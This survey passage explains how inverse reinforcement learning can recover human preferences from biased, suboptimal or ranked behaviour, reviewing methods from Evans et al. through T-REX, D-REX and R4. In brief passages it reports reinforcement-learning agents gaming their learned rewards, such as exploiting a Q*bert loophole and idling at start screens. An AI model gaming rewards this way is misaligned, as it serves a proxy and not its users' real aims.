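Discounting can explain her path. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −4 one step later, while the café is worth nothing on arrival and 18 one step later. From the start, D1 is three steps away and D2 is four. The café is six steps away by the path past D2, or eight by a detour that avoids it. With k = 1, the discounted values are:

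| Position | D1 | D2 | Café, past D2 | Café, by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.70 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| One step from D2 | – | 3.67 | 3.60 | – |

Evans and colleagues call Alice Naive. She plans as if her future self will weigh the options as she does now, so she heads for the café and gives in at D2. Beth has the same preferences but is Sophisticated, meaning that she predicts her own change of mind. She knows that she would give in at D2 if she took the short path, so she takes the detour.

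With the other numbers fixed, Alice's path makes sense only if the café is worth between 13.6 and 18.3. If it were worth less, she would have gone to D1, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted D2. Beth's path makes sense only if the café is worth between 17 and 18.3.

The paper's learner treats the person's utilities, beliefs, discount strength, noise and type as unknown, gives each a uniform prior, and updates them all together on the observed path. From Alice's walk it infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is Naive and likes the café more than doughnuts, though not by too much. If a noodle shop on the detour was closed, another possible explanation for Beth's walk is that she set out for noodles without knowing it was closed.

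In another example, someone eats doughnuts on two outings and takes Beth's detour to the café on a third. A model without time inconsistency infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the third outing as noise. The joint model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Evans and colleagues showed the same outings to 50 people, and 54 per cent judged that the person prefers the café. They took this as agreement with the model, but the margin of error was seven points, so the group may have been evenly split. The share of people who choose an answer also doesn't measure one learner's confidence in it.

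The agreement was clearer when people explained single walks. In one experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker had full knowledge and had gone to the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth's. Another 71 people, without this background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also favoured these explanations, because discounting can explain the walks only if the utilities fall in a narrow range. The walkers were imaginary, so human judgement was the only standard, and comparing the model with it can't reveal mistakes that people share.

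### One behaviour, many explanations

Evans and colleagues gave their learner a short list of possible biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer without one. They describe behaviour as the output of a planner applied to a reward function,

π = p(R).

The planner p is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner receives the complete policy, which is the action the person would take in every situation, so a lack of data isn't the problem.

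Even then, any reward function can explain any policy. The proof is one line long: let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. For a driver who always takes B, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What a robot maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best route | −0.1 × minutes − 0.5 × toll | Take B |
| Takes the worst route | 0.1 × minutes + 0.5 × toll | Take C, the slower toll road |
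| Takes B whatever the reward | Zero | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Copy the driver, including any mistakes |

This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell described in 2000. Watching an optimal demonstrator in different environments can narrow down the reward function, but here the learner already knows what the person would do everywhere, and all the pairs still fit.

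A robot that doesn't know which reward is right also has no policy that guarantees a small loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for every policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible for any policy under any reward. For example, in a single choice between two actions with rewards from −1 to 1, the largest possible loss is 2. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule can guarantee less.

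### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit equally well, a common rule is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. In every pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

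Adding only a few symbols to a program for the policy also turns it into one of the degenerate pairs, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy" or "reward whatever this policy does". These pairs are therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Similarly, adding two minus signs to any pair produces its opposite, in which both the planner and the reward function are negated.

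The size of the constant depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that represents the true pair by the single symbol 0. The results therefore apply only to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation and taking a maximum take little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones, but these results do not show it. They argue that a true account of a person would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, which people disagree about across cultures and even with themselves. Despite a long search, nobody has found a simple rule for separating people's preferences from their errors.

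None of these arguments is a proof. Human behaviour is complicated, so a complicated pair could still be the shortest way to produce it. Physicists have not finished their search for simple laws either, and one could "explain" the world's history with a single law that lists every event, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

The problem of the opposite pair remains even if the conjecture is false, because the true pair may not be the shorter one. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, and the opposite pair needs ten extra bits for its minus signs, the true pair is favoured by about a thousand to one. But for the driver who always takes B, the reward function paired with the worst-route planner needs no minus signs, and "take the minimum" is no longer to write than "take the maximum". Engineers often describe a task as a cost to minimise, which is harmless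 because they know it is a cost, but a learner that mistook it for a reward would seek out delays and tolls.

Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length still leaves the indifferent planner among the simplest explanations. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, because each degenerate pair has one trivial component. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would exclude these pairs, but it would allow others that use one degenerate explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

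### What would break the tie

The result doesn't prevent a learner from predicting or imitating people, since every pair that fits predicts the same behaviour. The choice of pair matters when the learner should do something the person would not do, such as take A because the driver is wrong about the toll.

To make that kind of correction, the learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational. It cannot infer these from behaviour alone. IRL already makes at least one such assumption, that β is above zero, which rules out the planner that takes the worst route.

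If the driver switches to A after passing a sign with the true price, the learner can infer that the driver was wrong about the toll and correct for it, but only if it also assumes that the sign changed the driver's beliefs and not their dislike of tolls.

In an example from the same paper, a poker player holds a full house that only one pair of cards could beat. Her opponent has been betting confidently, and she calls. If she wants his money, she is probably relying on the odds, but if she wants to flatter him by letting him win, she is probably taking his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. These two reward functions are opposites. Examining how she reached her decision could show which is right, but only if the learner can identify what each step in her reasoning represents.

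Nobody knows how many assumptions a learner would need. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples teach the learner to distinguish biases from preferences, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic one, the categories have no clear boundaries. Armstrong argues, for example, that the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number sways a person's judgement, is formally very close to a taste. A learner that did not already understand what a preference is would treat a psychology paper as more human behaviour to predict, and greater intelligence would not solve the problem.

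### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner with as few assumptions as possible. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This still doesn't exclude the opposite pair, so they also assumed either that the learner knows the person's reward function in some tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally.

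Their planner is a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of ordinary planning. When the rewards of some grid mazes are known, the learner trains the planner on those 7,000 mazes, then freezes it and searches for rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour in 1,000 other mazes. Under the near-optimality assumption, the learner first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

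The researchers simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones: Naive, Sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident about where their moves would lead. They also simulated a version of each with softmax noise. The table gives the true reward an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The first four methods use a neural network as the planner. The last uses an exact planning algorithm and assumes a nearly optimal demonstrator.

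| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume softmax | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, assume near-optimal | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
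| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner worked better on average, but much of the advantage came from handling noise. For all five biased demonstrators without noise, the exact planner did better than both learned ones, even though it did not account for the biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the errors from a neural network planner outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The test was also easy to score well on, because a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows the learner where it is. The learner can then earn nearly the maximum reward by going there and staying.

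When the researchers skipped the initial training on an optimal agent, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Yet in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, this learner correctly predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that had the initial training. This is an example of the Armstrong–Mindermann problem, since the model that predicted behaviour better had a nearly useless reward function.

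### When a bias reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much a bias would hurt learning if the learner knew exactly what the bias was. They started from the Bellman update, which an optimal planner applies repeatedly to find the value of each state:

V(s) ← max Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the maximum is over actions and the sum is over next states. Changing one part of this rule at a time produces different biases. A softmax average in place of the maximum adds noise, while distorted probabilities produce optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control. Changing how the person perceives gains and losses produces loss aversion, and a smaller γ or fewer updates makes the person short-sighted.

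They tested eight such biases in 20 random tasks, each with 64 possible reward functions. With 30 observed steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner identified the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational demonstrator. Many other strengths made learning harder.

A bias can help because rational people with different preferences often behave the same way. A rational driver takes B every day whether a unit of toll is worth three minutes or an hour, but a softmax driver takes A more often when the toll matters less, so the frequency of A helps distinguish the two preferences. Chan and colleagues proved that in some tasks with only two actions, rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while a softmax policy identifies it exactly. The proof assumes that the learner knows the exact probability of each action, but a learner who has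 watched ten trips can only estimate it.

They found a similar effect in a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough. The learner's uncertainty was log 4, or 1.386, before any demonstration. It was still 1.383 after a demonstration by the seven-step driver, but fell to 0.690 after one by the three-step driver, about the same as if two reward functions were equally likely and the others were ruled out.

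The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the learner treated biased people as softmax choosers, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstration. In one grid, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to affect their plan, and the softmax learner wrongly infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one, or better. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to do better than the softmax assumption. Chan and colleagues gave their learner the correct model of the planner, so their results show how useful that model would be but not how to find it.

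They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating, so that their behaviour reveals more about their preferences. Participants in *Showing versus Doing* adapted their behaviour for a similar purpose.

An approximate model of a bias may still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the learner correctly models the driver as overestimating the toll, but sets the driver's estimate at 6 when it is actually 8. It infers that a unit of toll is worth about 2.7 minutes to the driver. This is much closer to the true value of 2 than its original estimate of 4, but it is above 2.5, so the learner still takes B.

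## 2019–2021: rankings that let the learner outdo the demonstrator

In 2019, researchers began to improve on poor demonstrations without modeling the demonstrator's mistakes. They stopped assuming that a demonstration is better than every alternative and assumed only that it is better than some.

Suppose a driver has never found route B. The learner sees three drives: a roundabout 50-minute drive on free roads, route C (25 minutes, a toll of 4) and route D (40 minutes, free). If the learner treats D as the best route available, D has to be at least as good as B, which is also free and ten minutes shorter. This requires w_t ≤ 0, so the learner concludes that the driver doesn't mind longer drives, or even prefers them.

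Suppose the driver says that D was the best of the three drives and the wander the worst. D beats C only if w_c > 3.75w_t, and C beats the wander only if w_c < 6.25w_t. Both can hold only if w_t is positive, so the driver prefers shorter trips, and a unit of toll is worth between 3.75 and 6.25 minutes. For every value in that range, B is the best route, though none of the three drives took it. The ranking is also more informative than a trip by B, which showed only that a unit of toll is worth at least 2.5 minutes.

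The simplest ranking has two levels, success and failure. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, pointed out that people who learn by trial and error produce failures anyway, and that some tasks are easier to fail on purpose than to do well. Their method extends maximum causal entropy IRL to look for behaviour whose feature expectations match those of the successes and differ from those of the failures. On simulated and real-robot data, it converged faster and generalised better than the original method, especially with few successes. But the successes are still the standard of good behaviour that the learner tries to match.

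### T-REX: learning from a ranked list

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, allowed any number of levels. Their method, T-REX, takes a list of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and training minimises

−Σ log { exp(R(τ_j)) / [exp(R(τ_i)) + exp(R(τ_j))] },

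where the sum runs over pairs in which τ_j ranks above τ_i, and R(τ) is the sum of the predicted rewards along τ. This is the Bradley–Terry model again. The zero reward gives each pair a probability of one half, so any reward function that predicts the ranking better than chance can achieve a lower loss. Fitting the network requires no model of the environment and no knowledge of the demonstrator's actions. Reinforcement learning comes in only once, at the end, to find a policy for the finished reward function.

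Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network. T-REX therefore cuts short segments from the demonstrations and gives each pair of segments the ranking of the full demonstrations. As with the automatic labels of Ibarz and colleagues, some of these labels are wrong, because a bad demonstration can contain good segments. For most Atari games, the segment from the better demonstration also had to start no earlier than the one from the worse demonstration. This avoids comparing the end of a bad demonstration with the start of a good one, but it builds in the assumption that reward increases as the game goes on.

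In the first tests, three simulated robots had to run forward as fast as possible in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent at different stages of its training, and the researchers ranked them by their true returns. The table gives the distance travelled. The "ranked by time" column replaces the true ranking with the order in which the agent produced the demonstrations, assuming that a learner improves with practice.

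| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, ranked by time | Adversarial imitation | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
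| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

T-REX went further than the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings. In Hopper it twice came close to an agent trained on the true reward. It was much less successful in Ant. When it learned from the 12 worst demonstrations, it went three times as far as the best of them, but that robot had barely moved. With better demonstrations, it did far worse than the best one. The researchers also added the simulator's standard penalty for using a lot of force, so the ranking was not the only source of reward, though the penalty alone did not make the robots walk.

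For Atari, Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings per game from partly trained agents. They first ranked the recordings by true score. They then showed pairs of recordings to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, asked which showed better play, and took the majority of six answers.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers' ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
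| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero. With the workers' ranking, it did so in five of the eight games. The Beam Rider result came from a ranking only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time.

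An agent can score highly even when its learned reward is inaccurate. In Q\*bert, the predicted returns of new games matched their true scores poorly, but the agent found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the board, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games in which neither side pulled ahead.

The demonstrations were also weak. The expert whom Ibarz and colleagues recorded scored up to 19,844 in Beam Rider and 101,120 in Seaquest, far more than T-REX did in either game. When the demonstrations came from human novices, T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It scored below the best novice in Ms Pacman and in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero and the best novice scored 2,600. Both games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several goals.

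### D-REX: making the worse alternatives

Ranking demonstrations takes work, and it is difficult when they are all about equally good. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proposed producing the worse alternatives automatically. Their method, D-REX, has five steps:

1. Train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. This is called behavioural cloning.
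2. Run the cloned policy at several noise levels. At noise level η, replace each action with a random one with probability η.
3. Label every less noisy trajectory as preferred to every noisier one.
4. Fit a reward network to these pairs with the T-REX loss.
5. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy for that reward.

The second and third steps assume that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise makes the clone's behaviour worse. The driver's ten trips described earlier averaged 28.5 minutes and a toll of 1.2, while choosing among the four routes at random averages 28.75 minutes and a toll of 2. Noise therefore raises the toll a lot and the time a little. Weights proportional to these increases make B the best route, so the learner would take B every day, although the driver took it on only six mornings in ten.

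But suppose a thrifty driver takes D every day because they have never found B. D has a return of −4.0, while a random choice among the four routes averages −3.875. Noise therefore makes this driver's trips slightly better on average, and the automatic labels rank them in the wrong order. Random actions can expose occasional slips, but the clone learns a consistent mistake as normal behaviour.

Brown and his co-authors support the second assumption by counting mistakes. If the clone takes the best action with probability p and there are many actions, the noisy version makes a mistake at each step with probability 1 − p(1 − η). With p = 0.6 and 1,000 steps, the expected number of mistakes rises from 400 without noise to 700 at η = 0.5 and 1,000 at η = 1. The count assumes that p is the same everywhere and that the states visited are independent of one another. It also doesn't measure lost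 return, since some mistakes reduce return more than others. In their experiments, though, average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased.

### When the learner must come out ahead

Brown and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. Let J\* be the best possible return and J_D the demonstrator's average return, both under the true reward. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, and differs from the true reward by at most e in any state. The learner then beats the demonstrator whenever

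J\* − J_D > Δ + 2e / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the largest difference between the optimal policy and the learner's policy in the expected discounted total of any feature. The left side is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap, so a worse demonstrator is easier to beat. With γ = 0.99 and an error of at most 0.01 per state, the last term is 2. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the maximum return is 100, and the demonstrator has to fall short of the best return by more than 2 plus Δ. Every term depends on the true reward or on the policy that is optimal for it, so a learner can't check the condition for itself.

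Rankings reduce the error e. An optimal demonstration shows that it beats the alternatives, but not how those alternatives rank against each other. A complete ranking of all policies includes every inequality implied by the optimal policy, along with others, so the set of possible reward functions it leaves is never larger.

The researchers also estimated that each randomly chosen comparison halves the number of wrong reward functions that remain, so k comparisons leave 1/2^k of them. Ruling out 99 per cent would take log₂ 100 comparisons, or about seven.

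This is optimistic for small problems because the derivation assumes that the comparisons rule out all wrong reward functions equally often, whereas weights close to the true ones agree with almost every comparison. For a driver with two weights, if all directions of comparison are equally likely, k comparisons leave on average 1/(k + 1) of the circle of possible preferences. Seven comparisons therefore leave an eighth, and ruling out 99 per cent takes 99 comparisons. Halving is a better approximation when there are many features, because most wrong weights are then nearly at right angles to the true ones. D-REX's comparisons are also not random, since they all involve versions of the same clone.

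### What D-REX achieved

The table compares the best demonstration with D-REX and three other methods. In the last column, the agent received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in the game. Each score is an average over 20 trials, using whichever of three training runs had the highest true score.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning | Adversarial imitation | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
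| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

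D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong, where it did worse than all the other methods. Its Q\*bert score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Without that game, its average gain over the best demonstration in Atari was 39 per cent.

The last column shows that an agent can make some of the gains with little knowledge of the demonstrator's aims. Rewarding survival alone was enough to beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. It failed in Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can prolong the game by doing nothing, so D-REX must have learned something more in those games.

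D-REX also needed a fix in Atari, where some agents sat at the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely. Adding four recordings of an agent doing nothing, ranked below everything else, solved the problem. The paper acknowledges that this builds in some knowledge of the games and would be wrong for a task in which inaction is best.

### How much worse is a noisier trajectory?

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, objected that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. If three trajectories with increasing noise have predicted returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, the terms of the loss that contain r₂ depend on the gaps r₁ − r₂ and r₂ − r₃ in the same way. With r₁ and r₃ fixed, the loss is therefore lowest when r₂ is halfway between them, whether the middle trajectory had 1 per cent noise or 50 per cent.

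To find out how noise really affects performance, Chen and colleagues added it to fully trained agents in five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks. Performance followed an S-shaped curve,

σ(η) = c / [1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))] + y₀,

whose position and steepness varied from task to task. The fitted curves had an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. A curve with four adjustable numbers should fit better than a fixed rule, and these agents were much better than the clones that D-REX uses. Still, the gap is large enough to show that equal steps are often a poor description.

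Their alternative, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), starts with Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial IRL, which produces an initial policy and reward function. The learner adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the initial reward function, and fits the S-shaped curve to those scores. It then trains a new reward network so that each trajectory's total predicted reward matches the curve at its noise level. This last step uses a target score for each trajectory instead of pairwise preferences.

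The first reward can be unreliable on noisy behaviour because it was trained mainly on the current policy's behaviour. The researchers therefore also developed Noisy-AIRL, a version of adversarial IRL that includes noisy behaviour during training. The table gives the correlation between learned and true returns for both methods, each trained on trajectories from D-REX's cloning and from Noisy-AIRL.

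| Task | D-REX, cloning | SSRR, cloning | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

The paper's main comparison is between the first and last columns, which differ in both the data and the loss. In Hopper, nearly all of the improvement came from the new trajectories, since both methods did well with them and failed on cloned data. In Ant, SSRR needed the new trajectories to do well, but D-REX did worse with them.

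Policies trained on SSRR rewards earned 2,853 in HalfCheetah, 3,298 in Hopper and 3,944 in Ant, from demonstrations that averaged about 1,100. Policies trained on D-REX rewards earned 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185. For each method, the researchers used whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

They also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five deliberately weak human demonstrations. The arm succeeded on 75 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the policy from adversarial IRL, and its successful returns were 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations.

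A year later, the same researchers identified two remaining problems with noise. The damage depends on whether a random action falls at a critical moment, and random actions may not produce every kind of bad behaviour. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) replaced random noise with systematic ways of making a policy worse. The learned reward correlated with the true reward at least as well as before.

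### Keeping the uncertainty

T-REX and its successors return one reward function, even when others fit the ranking equally well. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) inferred a full posterior over reward functions instead. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler has to keep track of the best policy as it moves from one reward function to another. Their method, Bayesian REX, avoids this because its likelihood, the Bradley–Terry probability of the ranking, depends only on the returns of the demonstrations.

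The learner first trains a neural network to extract features from the game screen, then freezes all but the last layer. Each demonstration becomes a short list of feature totals, so testing a new set of weights takes only a few multiplications. A laptop can sample 100,000 reward functions in five minutes. For any proposed policy, the learner can then compute the return under each sampled reward function and report a lower bound that the true return should exceed with, say, 95 per cent probability. A policy with a high average return but a poor lower bound may be exploiting a mistake in some of the reward functions. The bound doesn't cover mistakes in the frozen features, because every sampled reward function uses those same features.

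### From rankings to ratings

Recent work has replaced the ranked list with a rating for each trajectory, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, present a method of this kind called R4. At each training step, R4 picks one trajectory from each of the n rating classes and ranks them by predicted return. It then minimises

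(1/n) Σ (predicted rank − rating)²,

where ranks and ratings both run from 0 to n − 1. If trajectories with ratings 1, 2 and 0 have predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which gives training no direction to follow, so R4 uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that give every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower one. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the network can represent the person's reward function, and that the soft ranks equal the true ones. A second theorem allows errors in the soft ranks of up to about 0.39 of a place when there are five classes.

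If the driver rates the wander "bad", C "neutral" and D "good", the loss is zero for any weights that make a unit of toll worth between 3.75 and 6.25 minutes. R4 therefore avoids the equal spacing that Chen and colleagues criticised. An earlier rating-based method, by White and colleagues (2024), pushes every return in a class towards the middle of that class and can rule out the person's true reward function. R4's guarantee does not show how close its learned reward function is to the person's own. Research from 2026 on demonstrators of different skill includes a counterexample to ranking-based estimators.

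With simulated ratings, R4 led to faster learning or higher final returns than the method of White and colleagues in all three tasks with a fixed set of ratings. In six tasks where the ratings arrived during training, the researchers compared R4 with that method and three others that learn from pairwise preferences. R4 learned significantly faster than all four methods in three tasks and reached higher final returns in four tasks. Each method received the same number of labels, but a person has to watch two trajectories to compare them and only one to rate it.

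Eight people then gave 100 ratings each in one or both of two simulated robot tasks. They used between 4 and 12 classes and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar scores. R4 still outperformed White and colleagues' method in both tasks, and participants rated the workload at about 2 out of 7. The researchers take the differing ratings as a sign that people value things the score leaves out. The differences could also be mistakes, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right because the researchers judged the trained robots by that same score.

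## 2020–2024: tests of the assumed alternatives and the assumed choice rule

A person who ranks or rates trajectories has seen all of them, but a learner working from a demonstration has to assume what the alternatives were and how the demonstrator chose among them. Between 2020 and 2024, several research groups worked out how an error in either assumption affects the inferred reward.

### One formula for several kinds of feedback

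Jeon and colleagues made both assumptions explicit in 2020. Their framework, reward-rational implicit choice, combines a choice set C and softmax choice with a grounding function ψ, which turns each option into robot behaviour. The grounding function is needed because people often give feedback that has no return of its own. A reward function can score a route, but not the words "avoid tolls". If R̄(c) is the average return of the trajectories that ψ assigns to option c, the person chooses c with probability

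P(c | R, C) = exp(β R̄(c)) / Σ exp(β R̄(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

Suppose a passenger can tell an autonomous car either to avoid tolls or to take a toll road, and the car treats all routes that fit an instruction as equally likely. "Avoid tolls" then means an even mix of B and D, with an average return of −3.5 for a passenger with the thrifty driver's weights. "Take a toll road" means an even mix of A and C, with an average return of −4.25. At β = 1, the passenger chooses "avoid tolls" with probability 0.68.

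The same formula covers many kinds of feedback, which differ only in the choice set and the grounding.

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could produce | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could give the robot's arm | The robot's planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
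| Switching off | Pressing the switch or doing nothing | Stopping at once and staying there, or finishing the plan |

Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a comparison between two trajectories, from which the robot can infer that stopping was probably better than what it was about to do. They likewise treat a designer's reward function as a choice among reward functions, based on the behaviour each one produces in training. They also apply the idea to the state of a room. If a carpet on the shortest path is spotless, people have probably been walking around it.

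People also choose which kind of feedback to give. If someone switches a robot off instead of correcting it, that suggests a small correction would not have been enough. But this inference is sound only if the person knew how to correct the robot. Jeon and colleagues give this warning about any implicit choice set: "since it is not explicitly observed, we may get it wrong".

### When the person did not know every option

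Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the learner is wrong about which options the person chose from. In their opening example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

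The driver who has never heard of route B is in the same position. Suppose this driver considers only A, C and D, and takes D. D beats A only if w_c ≥ 5w_t, and for anyone who dislikes longer drives this also ensures that D beats C. The learner should therefore conclude that a unit of toll is worth at least five minutes to the driver. If it wrongly includes B, it instead concludes that w_t ≤ 0, as in the ranking example, because B is free like D but shorter.

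This error also occurs with softmax choice. Suppose the learner starts by assigning equal probability to a driver who strongly dislikes tolls (w_t = 0.1, w_c = 1) and one who enjoys being on the road (w_t = −0.1, w_c = 0.5). After five trips by D, the odds in favor of the second driver are about 2 to 1 if the learner has the correct three routes, and about 166 to 1 if its choice set includes B.

Freedman and colleagues simulated errors of this kind in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. The simulated person and the robot had different sets of possible demonstrations. The person gave the best demonstration in their own set, and the robot used its set to infer weights for lava and for each time step. The researchers left out cases in which the person did something the robot considered impossible, because the robot could detect those cases and fall back on a safe policy.

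They sorted the remaining errors into five classes and ran 24 cases of each, using six random pairs of choice sets in each grid. The classes depend on which options the robot's set wrongly leaves out or adds, and on whether the person had access to the best option in either set. Regret is the true return the robot would have earned with the correct choice set minus the true return it earned, so it is negative when the error helps.

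| Robot leaves out some of the person's options | Robot adds options the person did not have | Best option available to the person | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.04 |
| No | Yes | Yes | −0.04 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | −0.001 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.228 |
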